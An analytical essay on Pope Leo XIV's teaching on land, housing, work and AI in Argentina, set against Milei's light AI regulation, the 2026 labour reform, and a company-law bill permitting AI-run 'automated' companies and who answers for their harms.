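Francis brought leaders of popular movements from many countries to Rome in October 2014 and spoke to them about land, housing and work (*tierra, techo y trabajo*, or "the three Ts"). He said that when he raised these subjects, some people concluded that he was a communist. In the prologue to a collection of his speeches, *Los Encuentros Mundiales de Movimientos Populares y nuestro pensamiento social* (Francisco, 2024), he wrote that the movements brought him their conclusions, he gave them his reflections, and together they created the slogan.

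The movements want secure access to land for the people who farm it, such as the market gardeners around La Plata, many of whom rent their plots on short leases. Their housing demands include legal title, water and sewers in the settlements. Their demand for work is for an income and some social protection for people who have already created their own jobs.

Argentina provides good evidence on land titles. In 1981 about 1,800 families, organised through a Catholic chapel, occupied wasteland in Solano, south of Buenos Aires. The state later tried to buy the land for them, but some owners went to court, so some families received titles and their neighbours did not. Sebastian Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky (2010) found that families with titles improved their houses more and kept their children in school longer, but hardly earned more and gained little extra access to credit. In an earlier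 study with Rafael Di Tella (2007), they found that titles also made people more favourable to free markets. A libertarian could therefore support the demand for titles as readily as a popular movement does.

Francis later linked the demands to technology. In a 2021 message published by MMTC, an international federation of Christian workers' movements, he asked technology companies to stop exploiting human weakness for profit, and he supported a basic income and a shorter working day. He also called members of the popular movements "social poets" because they create hope where there seems to be only exclusion. In *Encuentro de los Movimientos Populares* (Francisco, 2024), he called land, housing and work "sacred rights". He also criticised the use of pepper spray on protesters in Argentina, where Milei had been president for nine months.

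### Leo's address of October 2025

Leo first met the movements as pope on 23 October 2025, in Rome. Near the start of *Address of Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the World Meeting* (Leo XIV, 2025), he discussed the title of *Rerum novarum*, which means "new things". He said that people who look from the centre think of new things as AI or robotics, but he wanted to look from the periphery. From there, the important things are still a plot of land, a house and a job, which comfortable people assume everyone already has. He repeated that these three Ts are sacred rights and told the movements "I am with you".

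Leo XIV said that Leo XIII's encyclical was about the condition of workers and paid little attention to industrial machinery. He said the great injustice was exploitation then and is exclusion now. He noted the paradox that poor people may carry AI on their phones and still lack food or decent work. He also said that everybody should be involved in deciding how to manage new technology, not only political, scientific or academic elites.

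Leo's warning in Buenos Aires that AI can put jobs at risk matters most to people who have a job to lose. In the Rome address, his main concern was that technical progress can go on for decades without reaching the poorest, even if nobody loses a job because of it. He added that unions represent a shrinking share of workers, and that the Church should accompany the movements as it once helped to form union leaders. "Your many and creative initiatives can become new public policies and social rights," he said.

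### Whether they met him separately in Buenos Aires

Bastante's *León XIV reivindica, ante los Movimientos Populares, las tres ‘T’* reports that Leo spoke at the UCA to the popular movements and the world of work together. Some headlines suggest that he held a separate meeting with the movements in Argentina, including that article's own, which says he spoke "before the Popular Movements". The summary of Famiglia Cristiana's *Papa Leone* (2026) also says that he met the movements and does not mention unions or employers.

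Unionists, employers and movement leaders attended the same meeting, according to La Arena's *León XIV en la UCA* (2026). The five witnesses listed in Minuto Uno's *Los cinco testimonios que escuchó León XIV* (2026) also came from across these groups. UTEP sent representatives, according to the Rosario newspaper El Ciudadano.

Francis had given the movements their own world meetings. In Buenos Aires, Leo instead received them as part of the labour market, on the same footing as the CGT and the big farmers' associations. The movements have sought this kind of recognition for years, though it meant Leo gave them only a few sentences of his speech.

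In those sentences, which El Pregonero quotes, he said that waste pickers, small farmers and artisans "do not wait passively for the assistance of the State" but organise from below to find community solutions. He said that they plead for the three Ts, which Francis had often called demands of social justice. La Arena's report leaves out the reference to Francis, so the statement seems to be Leo's own. Leo obviously agreed with it, but "demands of social justice" is milder than the previous year's "sacred rights", because if people have a right to a house, somebody has a duty to see that they get one.

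The remark about not waiting for the state accurately describes how these trades began. Godoy was collecting cardboard before any programme paid her to. The cooperatives later grew with the help of public contracts and wage top-ups, so the remark is less true of that period. Milei's supporters could quote it as praise for self-reliance, while the movements could reply that they organised from below partly to win public money for work that benefits others.

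### Housework and care

Leo also praised the "discreet and sacrificial work" of running a home (quoted in Sol Prieto, *Eso que llaman amor*, 2026). According to official estimates in the same article, Argentines spend about 127 million hours a day on unpaid housework and care, and women do 96 million of them, or three-quarters. Women average six and a half hours a day and men just under four. If this work were paid, it would be worth 19.5 per cent of GDP, compared with 13.1 per cent for manufacturing.

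Much of what community kitchens do is the same work on a larger scale. Until the wage top-up, a woman who cooked for her children at home and then for eighty neighbours was usually paid for neither.

A government that took seriously the idea that housework and care are work would have to decide what follows from it. Argentina took one small step in 2021, when it began to credit mothers with one or more years of pension contributions for each child. Feminists can also object to Leo's praise of housework as discreet and sacrificial, which women may hear as a reason to go on doing most of it. Prieto says that the unequal division comes from cultural norms and political decisions, and asks what it would mean inside the Church if nobody were exempt from caring for others. Leo went further in Lima a few days later, where he spoke about the unequal sharing of housework and a "*machista* mentality".

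### How AI could reach people without formal jobs

AI can affect informal workers in several ways, even though a language model cannot do physical work such as pushing a cart through La Plata or cooking. The evidence for some of these effects is much stronger than for others.

Platform work is the clearest case, because software already manages it. In July 2018 riders for the delivery company Rappi in Buenos Aires stopped taking orders after changes to the way the app assigned them. The company then blocked some of the organisers' accounts. A labour judge ordered Rappi to restore them in March 2019, but an appeal court overturned the order. Blocking an account had much the same effect as dismissal, but the riders were not formally employees, so they lacked the ordinary protection against dismissal for union activity. Such cases concern riders and drivers, though, and few waste pickers or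 market gardeners get their work through an app.

AI may affect more people indirectly, by pushing those who lose other jobs into trades that AI itself hasn't changed. Suppose 200 *cartoneros* in a town collect 40 tonnes of cardboard a week, or 200 kilos each. If 50 newcomers join them and the town throws away no more cardboard than before, each person collects 160 kilos, and the original 200 each lose a fifth of their income.

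Researchers have found this pattern with industrial robots. Irene Brambilla and colleagues (2023) compared districts of Argentina, Brazil and Mexico and found that unemployment and informal work rose in the districts more exposed to robots, relative to those less exposed. Robots mainly replaced formal jobs, and informal work absorbed some of the people who would otherwise have been unemployed. Rafael Dix-Carneiro and Brian Kovak (2019) studied Brazilian regions that lost formal jobs after tariff cuts in the 1990s and found that many people moved into informal work only years later. Losing formal jobs does push people into informal work in Latin America, but the evidence comes from robots and imports. That AI will have the same effect is still a prediction, though a well-founded one, and Argentina's recent loss of registered jobs has other main causes.

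Governments in the region also use software to classify poor people. In 2018 the governor of Salta, the province Soledad Cuellar travelled from to address the Pope, promoted a system built with Microsoft that he said could identify, five or six years in advance, which girls would become pregnant as teenagers. Computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires found that the developers had tested it partly on data it had been trained on, which made it look far more accurate than it was. In Colombia, a scoring system called Sisbén helps decide which households qualify for social programmes, and the digital rights group Fundación Karisma has criticised the secrecy of its formula. Informal workers are especially exposed to mistakes by such systems because little of their income appears in official records.

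Online sales records can help sellers whom banks refuse get credit. Jon Frost and colleagues (2019) found that Mercado Libre, the Argentine online marketplace, predicted loan defaults among its small sellers more accurately than the credit bureau did, because it could use their sales history. Some sellers whom the bureau rated as high risk were good borrowers. But a collector who is paid in cash has no such history to show, and easier loans at high interest can leave poor families worse off.

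Data centres could compete with poor communities for land and water. The best-documented dispute is in Uruguay. In 2023, during a drought that made Montevideo's tap water salty, a lawsuit revealed that Google's planned data centre would use 7.6 million litres of water a day. Google then switched to an air-cooled design. In Argentina, OpenAI and Sur Energy announced a very large data centre in October 2025, but it would be in Patagonia, far from the settlements where most members of the movements live. The argument that it would harm small farmers still rests mostly on comparisons with other countries.

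In Rome, Leo said that competition for lithium threatens the stability of poor countries. Argentina is a major producer, and in March 2024 the highest court of Catamarca province stopped new permits around one salt flat until the government had studied the combined effect on its water. The ruling is evidence of a conflict over mining, but it is weak evidence about AI because most lithium goes into car batteries.

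AI has brought some work to poor neighbourhoods too. Milagros Miceli and colleagues (2020) studied a company in Buenos Aires that hired young people from very poor areas to label images for training AI systems. The workers valued having a registered job but had almost no say in the clients' labelling instructions. Newer systems may need less of this labour, and machines that recognise and sort waste could replace people in recycling plants. Argentine cooperatives have more immediate problems, including a fall in the price of cardboard after the government allowed scrap imports.

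### The dispute over welfare intermediaries

Milei's government accuses many movement leaders of having been "managers of poverty", who controlled access to benefits and used it to fill their marches. Even supporters of generous welfare have reason to take this seriously, because a woman is not free to stay at home on the day of a protest if a leader can remove her from a programme or her children from a food list. Emilio Pérsico, who led the Movimiento Evita, one of the largest movements, also had a plain conflict of interest. Under the previous government he was the official in charge of Potenciar Trabajo, which his own movement helped to run.

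The government chose to pay people directly instead. In January 2024 it doubled the universal child allowance, which goes to parents, and cut the funding that passed through organisations. It also opened a complaints hotline, and thousands of callers said that leaders had threatened them or demanded part of their money.

Courts have found serious abuses in some organisations. The best-known conviction, which predates Milei's presidency, is that of Milagro Sala, the leader of the Túpac Amaru movement. A court in Jujuy sentenced her in 2019 to 13 years in prison over the diversion of public money meant for housing, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2022. A United Nations panel had earlier called her pre-trial detention arbitrary. In 2024 the federal judge Sebastián Casanello indicted Eduardo Belliboni of Polo Obrero, a Trotskyist organisation outside UTEP, and others in a case about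 misused funds and threats to recipients. An indictment means the judge saw enough evidence to continue, and Belliboni denies wrongdoing.

The audits are harder to interpret. The ministry said in 2024 that it could not verify nearly half of the community kitchens it had checked. Some may never have existed. The movements replied that the register was out of date, that some kitchens had moved, and that others had closed because the ministry had stopped sending food. In May 2024 Casanello, the same judge, sided with them on the last point and ordered the ministry to produce a plan for distributing about 5,000 tonnes of food it was keeping in two warehouses.

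Earlier, in 2022, the tax agency flagged about 250,000 recipients of Potenciar Trabajo whose purchases or property did not seem to fit the rules. This suggests poor control over who received the money, but it does not show that any leader took a share. None of these findings shows how common extortion was across hundreds of organisations.

The movements also defend their role in running kitchens and certifying hours. They say that the state asked them to do this because it had nobody in the settlements who could, and that members' contributions are like union dues. The comparison holds only if members can refuse to pay without losing anything, which the complainants dispute. The state could pay benefits directly and still hire a cooperative to collect waste or cook meals, with inspectors to check that the work is done. That would remove most of a leader's power over individuals without abolishing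 the organisation.

At the UCA, Leo did not mention the accusations. In Rome he had recalled that popular leaders "have often been viewed with suspicion and even persecuted", a remark closer to the movements' position. But in Buenos Aires, as La Arena quotes him, he said that the state should help intermediate bodies to act while "keeping the regulatory power for the common good". Kitchens asking for food and a government auditing them can both cite that statement.

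The members who spoke during the visit preferred to talk about their work. In her few minutes with the Pope, San Martín asked for respect for the people she collects with. Godoy, interviewed the same day at a recycling plant in Lomas de Zamora, remembered meeting Jorge Bergoglio in the street during her first year as a *cartonera*. She was lifting a pot of hot food for homeless people, and he wanted to carry it for her.

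## The Milei government's case for little AI regulation

On 4 June 2026, ten days after the Vatican released *Magnifica humanitas*, Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, invited the world's AI companies to Argentina in a Financial Times column. They promised to let AI develop without "the deadly hand of premature and poorly understood regulation", according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and 'unregulated' AI in Argentina* (2026).

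### What the column offered

Milei and Sturzenegger started from the Dutch East India Company, which they credit with introducing limited liability in 1602. Under limited liability, investors can lose only the money they put in, so they are readier to back risky projects. The two men argued that modern prosperity needed this legal invention as much as it needed machines. As aicounsel (2026), in *Law, Updated, Plus Machine*, sets out, they then made three promises:

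- Argentina will keep AI largely unregulated.
- It will recognise a new kind of company that AI agents or robots run.
- It will offer low corporate taxes and let shareholders choose which corporate governance law applies to them.

The companies would have to name their ultimate owners. According to Política Argentina's *Milei apuesta a la IA sin controles previos* (2026), the two men wrote that Argentina has no interest in becoming a haven for illicit capital. iProfesional's *Milei llevó al Financial Times su plan para desarrollar la IA* (2026) reports that the government had already sent a bill to Congress.

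The policy is probably less extreme than the word "unregulated" suggests. Two weeks later Milei wrote that AI companies would be subject to the law "in exactly the same way as any conventional corporation". He objects to controls that apply before anything has gone wrong. On that reading, a bank could use lending software without prior approval, but a customer it cheated could still sue.

### The argument in its strongest form

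The first argument is economic growth. Milei made it most fully on 18 June, in an official reply to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had criticised the column. In Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), he wrote that the Industrial Revolution multiplied world output roughly two-hundredfold. The world's population has grown about eightfold since 1800, so the gain per person is much smaller, but that gain is still the main reason most people are no longer desperately poor. If AI can do something similar, even a short delay is expensive, particularly for a country that has hardly grown in a decade.

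Rules can cause such delays when legislators write them too early. In 1865 the British Parliament required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on the road, and the requirement lasted until 1896, when German and French firms were already selling cars. Victims of a dangerous product can complain to a newspaper, but nobody can identify the mechanics who would have had jobs without a rule like that. The government's best argument is that regulators therefore have a reason to be too cautious.

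Prior control has also worked in some cases. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide, and Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US drug regulator, held up approval because the evidence on safety was too thin. She did not yet know that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed thousands of children in countries that had allowed it, but very few in the United States. Prior control makes most sense when a mistake would be grave and permanent. A supermarket can correct a bad stock forecast the next week, so Milei's approach suits that kind of software well, but hospital software much less.

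The government also argues that a poor country can compete by regulating lightly. Argentina cannot outspend the United States or China on research, but it can change its laws cheaply. In 2024 Demian Reidel, then Milei's chief economic adviser, said that investing in Argentina would give technology companies "a hedge" against growing regulatory risk in the United States and Europe, according to El Cronista. An opinion piece in the Buenos Aires Times (2026) compares the plan with Ireland's use of its legal framework to attract foreign companies.

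Ireland is a mixed precedent. It offered low taxes, but also access to the European market and laws that investors expected to last. Companies there have to follow EU rules on data and now on AI. In Argentina, the next president could reverse Milei's policies. The government's answer is the RIGI, a 2024 scheme that guarantees large investors stable taxes for 30 years. That may reassure a company more than the absence of an AI law, since Congress could pass one at any time.

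Finally, Milei argues that AI will not leave most people without work. In his reply to Harari, he wrote that capital takes time to build and that "demand must keep pace with supply". He reasoned that if a few people owned everything and the rest could buy nothing, companies would have no customers and the process would "simply grind to a halt".

This argument has two gaps. A wholesaler that replaces its clerks saves all their wages but loses only the tiny part of its sales that depended on their spending, so each company has a reason to automate even if all of them together end up with fewer customers. And an AI company in Patagonia could sell to clients abroad without needing Argentine customers. Milei may be right that automation cannot cause an economy to collapse permanently, but a long bad period is quite possible. Robert Allen (2009) estimated that between 1780 and 1840, a period longer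 than most working lives, British output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by only 12 per cent. Milei concedes that the Industrial Revolution brought "its share of sorrows" and that there will be adjustments with AI.

Some supporters of free markets also have reservations about Milei. An editorial from Faro UDD (2026), a centre at a Chilean university, describes him as an entrepreneur of institutions who will do anything to attract capital. It says classical liberals do not fully identify with either his answer to AI or the Pope's.

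### What investors have announced and built

In October 2025 OpenAI and the Argentine firm Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for the largest project, Stargate Argentina, a data centre in Patagonia that would cost up to 25 billion dollars and use up to 500 megawatts. OpenAI would be the main customer, while Sur Energy and a cloud provider would build and run the centre. AgendAR's *La IA y la Argentina* (2026) found that by September 2026 nobody had announced a final investment decision or started construction, and the companies had not named the cloud provider.

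Other projects are also at an early stage. Reuters reported in September that investors were looking at Patagonia for its cool climate, wind, shale gas and empty land (Miller). Construction had started on almost none of the projects, according to The Next Web's *Tech companies are scouting Argentine Patagonia for AI data centres, Reuters reports*. Salesforce, an American software company, has announced an investment of 500 million dollars over five years, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams* (2026). The same article counts 29 data centres in Argentina and 5,427 in the United States, and reports that the Argentine power grid barely meets existing needs.

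Restrictions elsewhere seem to help Argentina, as Reidel had suggested. On 3 November voters in the United States sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots. Serrichio (2026) reports in *Las recientes elecciones en EEUU reavivaron el interés por la construcción* that in the following days American investors and clients telephoned Tomás Ocampo, the head of the Argentine company Unblock Energy, to ask about building in Patagonia. Ocampo said that so many announcements had come to nothing that he preferred to wait until he had something concrete.

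AgendAR argues that data centres go to countries with reliable electricity, grid connections, quick permits and long contracts with an identifiable partner. If so, light regulation of AI is a small part of what Argentina needs to attract them. A government could speed up permits and build power lines while requiring employers to explain automated dismissals.

Data centres would also create few jobs directly. Even if Stargate Argentina created 1,000 permanent jobs, a high number for one data centre, the investment would come to 25 million dollars per job. Argentina lost more than 100,000 registered private-sector jobs in the year to July 2026. The stronger economic argument for such projects is that they would bring in dollars and construction work, and perhaps attract other firms.

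### Spending cuts and the labour reform

AI policy is part of a programme that Milei says he will not soften. "I am not going to engage in populism," he said in August (Crux, 2026), the same week that thousands of Argentines went to pray to Saint Cajetan, the patron of work. The archbishop of Buenos Aires, Jorge García Cuerva, told the pilgrims that people needed two or more jobs to get by or were falling into debt (Ynet's *Pope Leo XIV heads to Argentina as Church clashes with Milei*). Milei's cuts helped end very high inflation, which had hurt poor workers badly. They also removed many of the officials who enforce labour law, so a worker with a complaint about an algorithm depends more on the courts.

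The largest change to working life is the Boletín Oficial's *Ley de Modernización Laboral*, Law 27,802, which Congress passed in February 2026. Its main effects on dismissal, unions and bargaining are these:

- **Dismissal.** Employers still owe one month's pay for each year of service, but they calculate it only on normal monthly pay, according to El Cronista. Courts had often included other payments. The law also creates funds from which employers can pay severance.
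- **Strikes.** Unions must keep more services running during a strike, at least 75 per cent in those the law calls essential.
- **Bargaining.** An agreement at one company can override the agreement for its whole sector. Expired agreements, which used to stay in force until the two sides signed a new one, lose part of their protection.
- **Platforms.** The law treats delivery riders and drivers who work through apps as independent, not as employees.

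A clerk who earns a million pesos a month and loses her job after ten years is owed 10 million pesos in severance. If a court had counted a twelfth of her annual bonus of one month's pay, she would have received about 10.8 million. That difference alone will seldom decide whether a company buys software. Greater certainty about the amount owed may matter more, because it makes both hiring and dismissing people less risky.

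In March a labour judge suspended more than 80 of the law's articles, including those on strikes and union representation, at the request of the CGT (La Voz de San Justo's *Tras una presentación de la CGT, la Justicia suspendió la aplicación* (2026)). The labour appeals chamber set the suspension aside in April, and after a dispute over which court had jurisdiction, a federal administrative judge revoked it, El Cronista reported. On 7 May the Supreme Court refused to hear a direct appeal from the government (La Voz de San Justo, 2026). The law was therefore in force when Leo arrived, although none of these rulings settled whether the articles are constitutional.

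The government says the old system failed and left millions of Argentines in informal work (El Cronista). That claim has some support, since the number of private formal jobs had barely changed in ten years, and the old rules applied for most of that time. CTA (2026), a union federation, calls the reform part of a systematic offensive against workers' rights that began within hours of Milei taking office. Registered employment kept falling after the law took effect, but a few months in a weak economy are not enough to judge it.

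For workers facing automation, bargaining rules probably matter more than severance rules. Leo's principle of subsidiarity might even favour company-level talks, because a company's staff know how the software works in practice. But a union at one small firm has much less power than one that negotiates for a whole sector, and the firm can truthfully say that its competitors have made no such promises.

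### Where Milei and Leo disagree

Milei wants the law to protect property and contracts and to punish wrongdoing afterwards. Leo also wants it to guide technology towards the common good. The difference is greatest for someone whose job disappears. When a company replaces a clerk with software and pays her severance, it hasn't broken a contract or damaged her property. Leo thinks she may still have been wronged, but a system that only punishes wrongdoing afterwards can't help her, however well the courts work.

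Milei and Leo also measure progress differently. Milei looks at output and productivity and expects jobs to follow, while Leo treats access to work as a measure of progress in itself. If AI doubled Argentina's output but a fifth of its workers lost their jobs for good, Milei could, based on his column, call that a success so far, while Leo would call it a failure.

Milei leaves most of the burden of adjustment with the people who have to adjust, because he believes growth will offer them something better. Leo wants employers and the state to share that burden, but neither man says how much. Milei could fairly reply that a government that has run out of money cannot retrain anyone, so balancing the budget had to come first. But that argument only supports delaying state help, and it gets weaker with each year of surplus.

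Milei and Leo also disagree about power. Milei fears governments more than companies, because only governments have a monopoly on force, and he expects AI to make it easier to start small firms. In a column for The Economist, he and Sturzenegger argued that regulating to keep companies from becoming dominant can hold back innovation, according to Forbes Uruguay's *Milei y Sturzenegger defienden la no regulación de la IA*. Leo worries that a few companies control the technology. Both could be right about different parts of the industry. For example, two people in Córdoba may soon be able to run a firm that used to need twenty, but they would rent their AI from one of a few suppliers. AgendAR reports that five American companies invested 416 billion dollars in 2025, mostly in the infrastructure that small firms would depend on.

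### The dispute over social justice

On 18 November, a week after Leo left Argentina, Milei received an honorary doctorate at the University of Belgrano and said that "the idea of social justice sinks us", as does "the idea of living off others" (La Arena's *Se fue León XIV y Milei volvió a la carga* (2026)). He argued that redistribution treats people unequally before the law, discourages saving and reduces investment (iProfesional's *La justicia social nos hunde* (2026)).

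The best philosophical support for Milei comes from Friedrich Hayek, one of the economists he most admires. In *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), Hayek argued that only people's actions can be just or unjust, and that market incomes are neither because nobody decides how much each person earns. He thought a government that tries to correct those incomes has to treat people differently, taking from some and giving to others according to what officials think they deserve.

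The usual reply is that people do choose the rules of a market and can foresee many of their effects. Milei's own column supports this reply, because he argues there that limited liability, a legal invention, changed history, and he wants to design another such invention. If legislators can write company law to produce growth, they can also ask who will gain from it.

The RIGI also makes it harder for Milei to appeal to equality before the law, because it gives large investors 30 years of stable taxes that a bakery in Rosario does not get. He could reasonably answer that he wants low taxes for everyone and has to start somewhere. But that defence accepts that results can justify unequal treatment, as defenders of redistribution also argue.

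Leo and Milei also mean different things by "social justice". Milei means the state taking money from some people to give to others. In Catholic teaching, a society is socially just when it provides the conditions for people and groups to obtain what they are due, including fair wages, the right to organise and a chance to work. Taxes are one way to achieve this. Francis's emphasis was closer to what Milei attacks when he called on the state to exercise a "central role of redistribution and social justice" (Buenos Aires Times' *Contradicting Milei, Pope Francis says that state must guarantee 'social justice'*). At the UCA, Leo spoke of redistributing opportunities and said the market had a part in this. A libertarian would still object if the state had to tax people to provide those opportunities.

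### What they have in common

Parts of Milei's speech at Belgrano overlapped with Leo's views. Milei said that punishing the culture of work sinks the country, and that Argentines who once asked for welfare now ask for jobs. Leo also prefers a job to permanent aid. In 2025 he told Argentine industrialists that business can be an engine of inclusion when it serves the common good (Leo XIV), and at the UCA he warned against a state that takes over what communities can do themselves.

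Leo and Milei accept these ideas for different reasons. Leo wants to limit the state so that families, unions and cooperatives can do their part, and he expects the state to help them. Milei's main reason is to protect individuals and their property. They could agree to let a cooperative of waste pickers run its own recycling plant but disagree about whether the city should pay for the trucks.

### How the government and its opponents used the speech

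Officials at first welcomed Leo's address of 8 November, which Milei attended. People close to the president and his sister Karina called it "even-handed" and "very good", according to Obarrio (2026), in *El Papa habló de economía, salarios y jubilados ante Milei*. El Ágora Digital, an outlet critical of the government, accused the ruling party, La Libertad Avanza, of trying to claim the Pope's message for itself, and said the UCA speech had made this harder (*El Papa reivindicó la justicia social y complicó la maniobra de LLA*, 2026).

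By 10 November, officials were complaining that everyone took the Pope to be talking to Milei when "the message is for everyone", Obarrio (2026) reports in *El Gobierno lamenta que "todos interpretan que el Papa le habla*. They said the president had asked people not to politicise the visit, but admitted that the Pope's statements affected libertarian arguments.

Opponents did politicise it. An opinion piece in Diario Junio said that nobody had ever challenged Milei so directly before so many people. It also explained Leo's views by the history of the Jesuits, although he is an Augustinian. In Perfil's *El Papa también habla de algoritmos* (2026), the computer scientist Antonio Martínez contrasted the Pope's proposals on AI with the government's "total deregulation". Martínez exaggerated both sides of a real contrast. He wrote that Leo had warned that unregulated automation destroys jobs,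 but Leo said it can put them at risk. He also wrote that the government considers any regulation an obstacle, but Milei accepts that ordinary law applies to AI companies.

### Criticism of Milei or general teaching?

Leo signed *Magnifica humanitas* on 15 May, before the Financial Times column appeared, so he did not develop his teaching on AI as a reply to Milei. In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) addressed the encyclical to a much wider public than Argentina's. Most of what he said at the UCA about work, profit and unions also repeats earlier documents.

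After the visit, Leo said he had privately asked Milei to attend to the neediest in society, according to El Ágora Digital's *León XIV le pidió a Milei que atienda "a los más necesitados"* (2026). The request was about the poor, not AI, and a pope could make it to almost any president. But Leo also repeated on Monday the line about the economy that had caused a stir on Sunday. Together, the request and the repetition suggest that he knew how Argentines would interpret his words and did not mind.

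Leo most likely gave his usual teaching and let it apply to his hosts. The officials were right that the message was for everyone, but a warning about deregulated automation concerned their government more directly than most, because few others had promised in an international newspaper to keep AI unregulated.

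## Companies run by AI and who answers for the harm they do

Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace Argentina's company law on 29 May 2026, according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval. Among other things, the bill would let a company operate through AI agents with no employees. In an address at the Vatican on 30 October, Leo opposed giving AI systems legal personality. The bill does not do that, so the two positions conflict less directly than many headlines suggested, but they do conflict over who pays when such a company harms somebody.

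### A bakery as a legal person

Legal personality allows companies, as well as people, to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Suppose two sisters in Rosario form a company to run a bakery and put 10,000 dollars into it. The company owns the ovens and signs the lease. If a flour bill goes unpaid, the supplier has to sue the company, not the sisters.

The sisters also have limited liability, so they can lose only what they put in. If a shelf collapses on a customer, a court might award her $50,000 when everything the company owns is worth $15,000. The sisters lose the bakery but keep their homes, and the customer goes without the other $35,000. She could still sue a manager who knew the shelf was loose. A court can also make the owners pay if they used the company as a front.

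The flour supplier could have asked for cash in advance, but the injured customer had no such protection. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman therefore argued in 1991 that shareholders should pay for injuries in proportion to their shares, even if they owed more than they had invested. Companies that couldn't pay for the harm they did were a problem long before AI, and legislators have mostly ignored this proposal.

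### What the bill requires

Under the government's text, *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), a company is "automated" if it does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no staff for its ordinary operation. Any existing type of company can be automated. The founders say so in the company's statutes and add the word *Automatizada* to its name. One founder is enough, and the registry must register a simplified company within 24 hours. The company needs no physical office and may pursue any lawful activity.

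Article 88 puts one or more human or legal persons in charge of management and forbids them to delegate the post. If the manager is itself a company, it must appoint one human being to do the job. Under article 102, managers may let AI take decisions, but they remain responsible and must configure and supervise the system. A company with only one manager must also name a substitute, unless it has a supervisory body. An automated company could therefore run with a single human manager and a substitute who acts only when the manager is absent.

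The company pays from its own assets for any harm its AI causes. Its owners normally have limited liability, even for debts to workers or the tax office. Managers pay only if they acted intentionally or negligently. Founders can set the capital at any amount, and the articles on automated companies, capital and management don't require insurance.

Those articles don't grant a tax break either, although the headline of Il Sole 24 Ore's *Argentina, nella riforma Milei società gestite dall'AI con responsabilità limitata* (2026) mentions tax breaks. The headline may reflect the low corporate taxes that Milei and Sturzenegger promised in the Financial Times. Even without a tax break, a company with no employees would avoid payroll contributions, which cost employers roughly a quarter of wages.

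The bill also creates a new type of company, the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). Its rules run as software, usually on a shared digital ledger, and its members hold tokens instead of ordinary shares. A DAO may be wholly autonomous, but it must have a human legal representative and record who owns the tokens. The representative is liable only for intentional harm, abuse of powers, or breaking the law, the statutes or instructions. It is unclear whether a DAO also needs a manager, because the general rules apply to it only where they fit its type.

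### Does the AI become a person?

Article 3 of the bill makes the company the legal person, as Argentine law already does. The bill's text doesn't support the claim in EFE's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) that it grants legal personality to artificial intelligence. An AI agent could not own the company's money or sue anyone. It also could not be a founder or manager, because both must be human or legal persons. If a bakery replaced its baker with a robot, the bakery would be the same legal person as before.

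The mistake is understandable, since Milei himself titled his reply to Harari *Legal personhood for AI companies*. El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*, written before the bill reached Congress, explains that Argentine law does not allow a company without people behind it. The bill largely keeps that principle but requires very few people.

An AI could still gain much of what legal personality offers by acting through a company. If a company's AI agent negotiates contracts, pays suppliers and closes customers' accounts while the manager checks in once a month, outsiders will deal only with the AI. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that someone in the United States could form a company, put it under the control of software and then withdraw, leaving it with no members. The Argentine bill would make that harder because it requires both the owner and the manager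 to be a human or legal person.

### The bill's progress in Congress

Sturzenegger defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June. The objections concerned liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, 2026). The debate then stalled until August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). When it resumed, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, clashed with Ricardo Nissen, a company lawyer who used to run the capital's company registry. Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen* (2026) lists the automated company among the most disputed parts of the bill.

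El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the government decided to change the rules on automated companies because of the objections. On 19 August Bullrich said the management of these companies should include at least one legal person competent to control automated systems. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) calls this a radical change and says the original bill had not required anyone to be responsible.

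On paper, the change is smaller than that, because the May text already required a manager for an automated company and a human representative for a DAO. Bullrich added a test of competence, which is useful because the May text bars bankrupts and some convicted criminals from management but doesn't require managers to know anything about AI. Its list of disqualifications also doesn't stop one person from managing fifty automated companies at once.

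The Senate was not going to vote on the plan before the second week of September. EFE still described it as a bill on 27 September, as did Abel (2026), in *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA*, on 2 October. It is unclear whether the Senate voted in the following two months. Either way, the law cannot be in force in December 2026, because it would take effect 180 days after publication. Even if Congress had passed the bill and published it on 2 October, it would not apply until the end of March 2027.

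Members of the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados, have introduced bills of their own. The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* also covers automated companies and DAOs but puts "human responsibility" in its title. The *Ley de Responsabilidad Civil por Daños de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* deals with compensation for people harmed by AI systems.

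### Leo's argument of 30 October

Leo told the AI experts at the Vatican that "machines are tools, not persons", according to Perfil's *León XIV alertó sobre el poder de los agentes de IA* (2026). He said that some people now propose giving AI systems rights or even legal personality. He did not mention Argentina, and the idea of legal personality for AI is older than Milei's bill. In 2017 the European Parliament asked for a study of giving the most autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons". More than 150 experts signed a letter opposing this status, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

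His reasoning, set out in steps, is roughly this:

1. AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what responsibility is.
2. They therefore cannot answer for what they do.
3. If the law treats them as persons, it may hide the responsibility of the people who make and use them.
4. Anyone they harm would then have to face "an entity without a face".
5. The law should therefore refuse them personality and keep responsibility with human beings.

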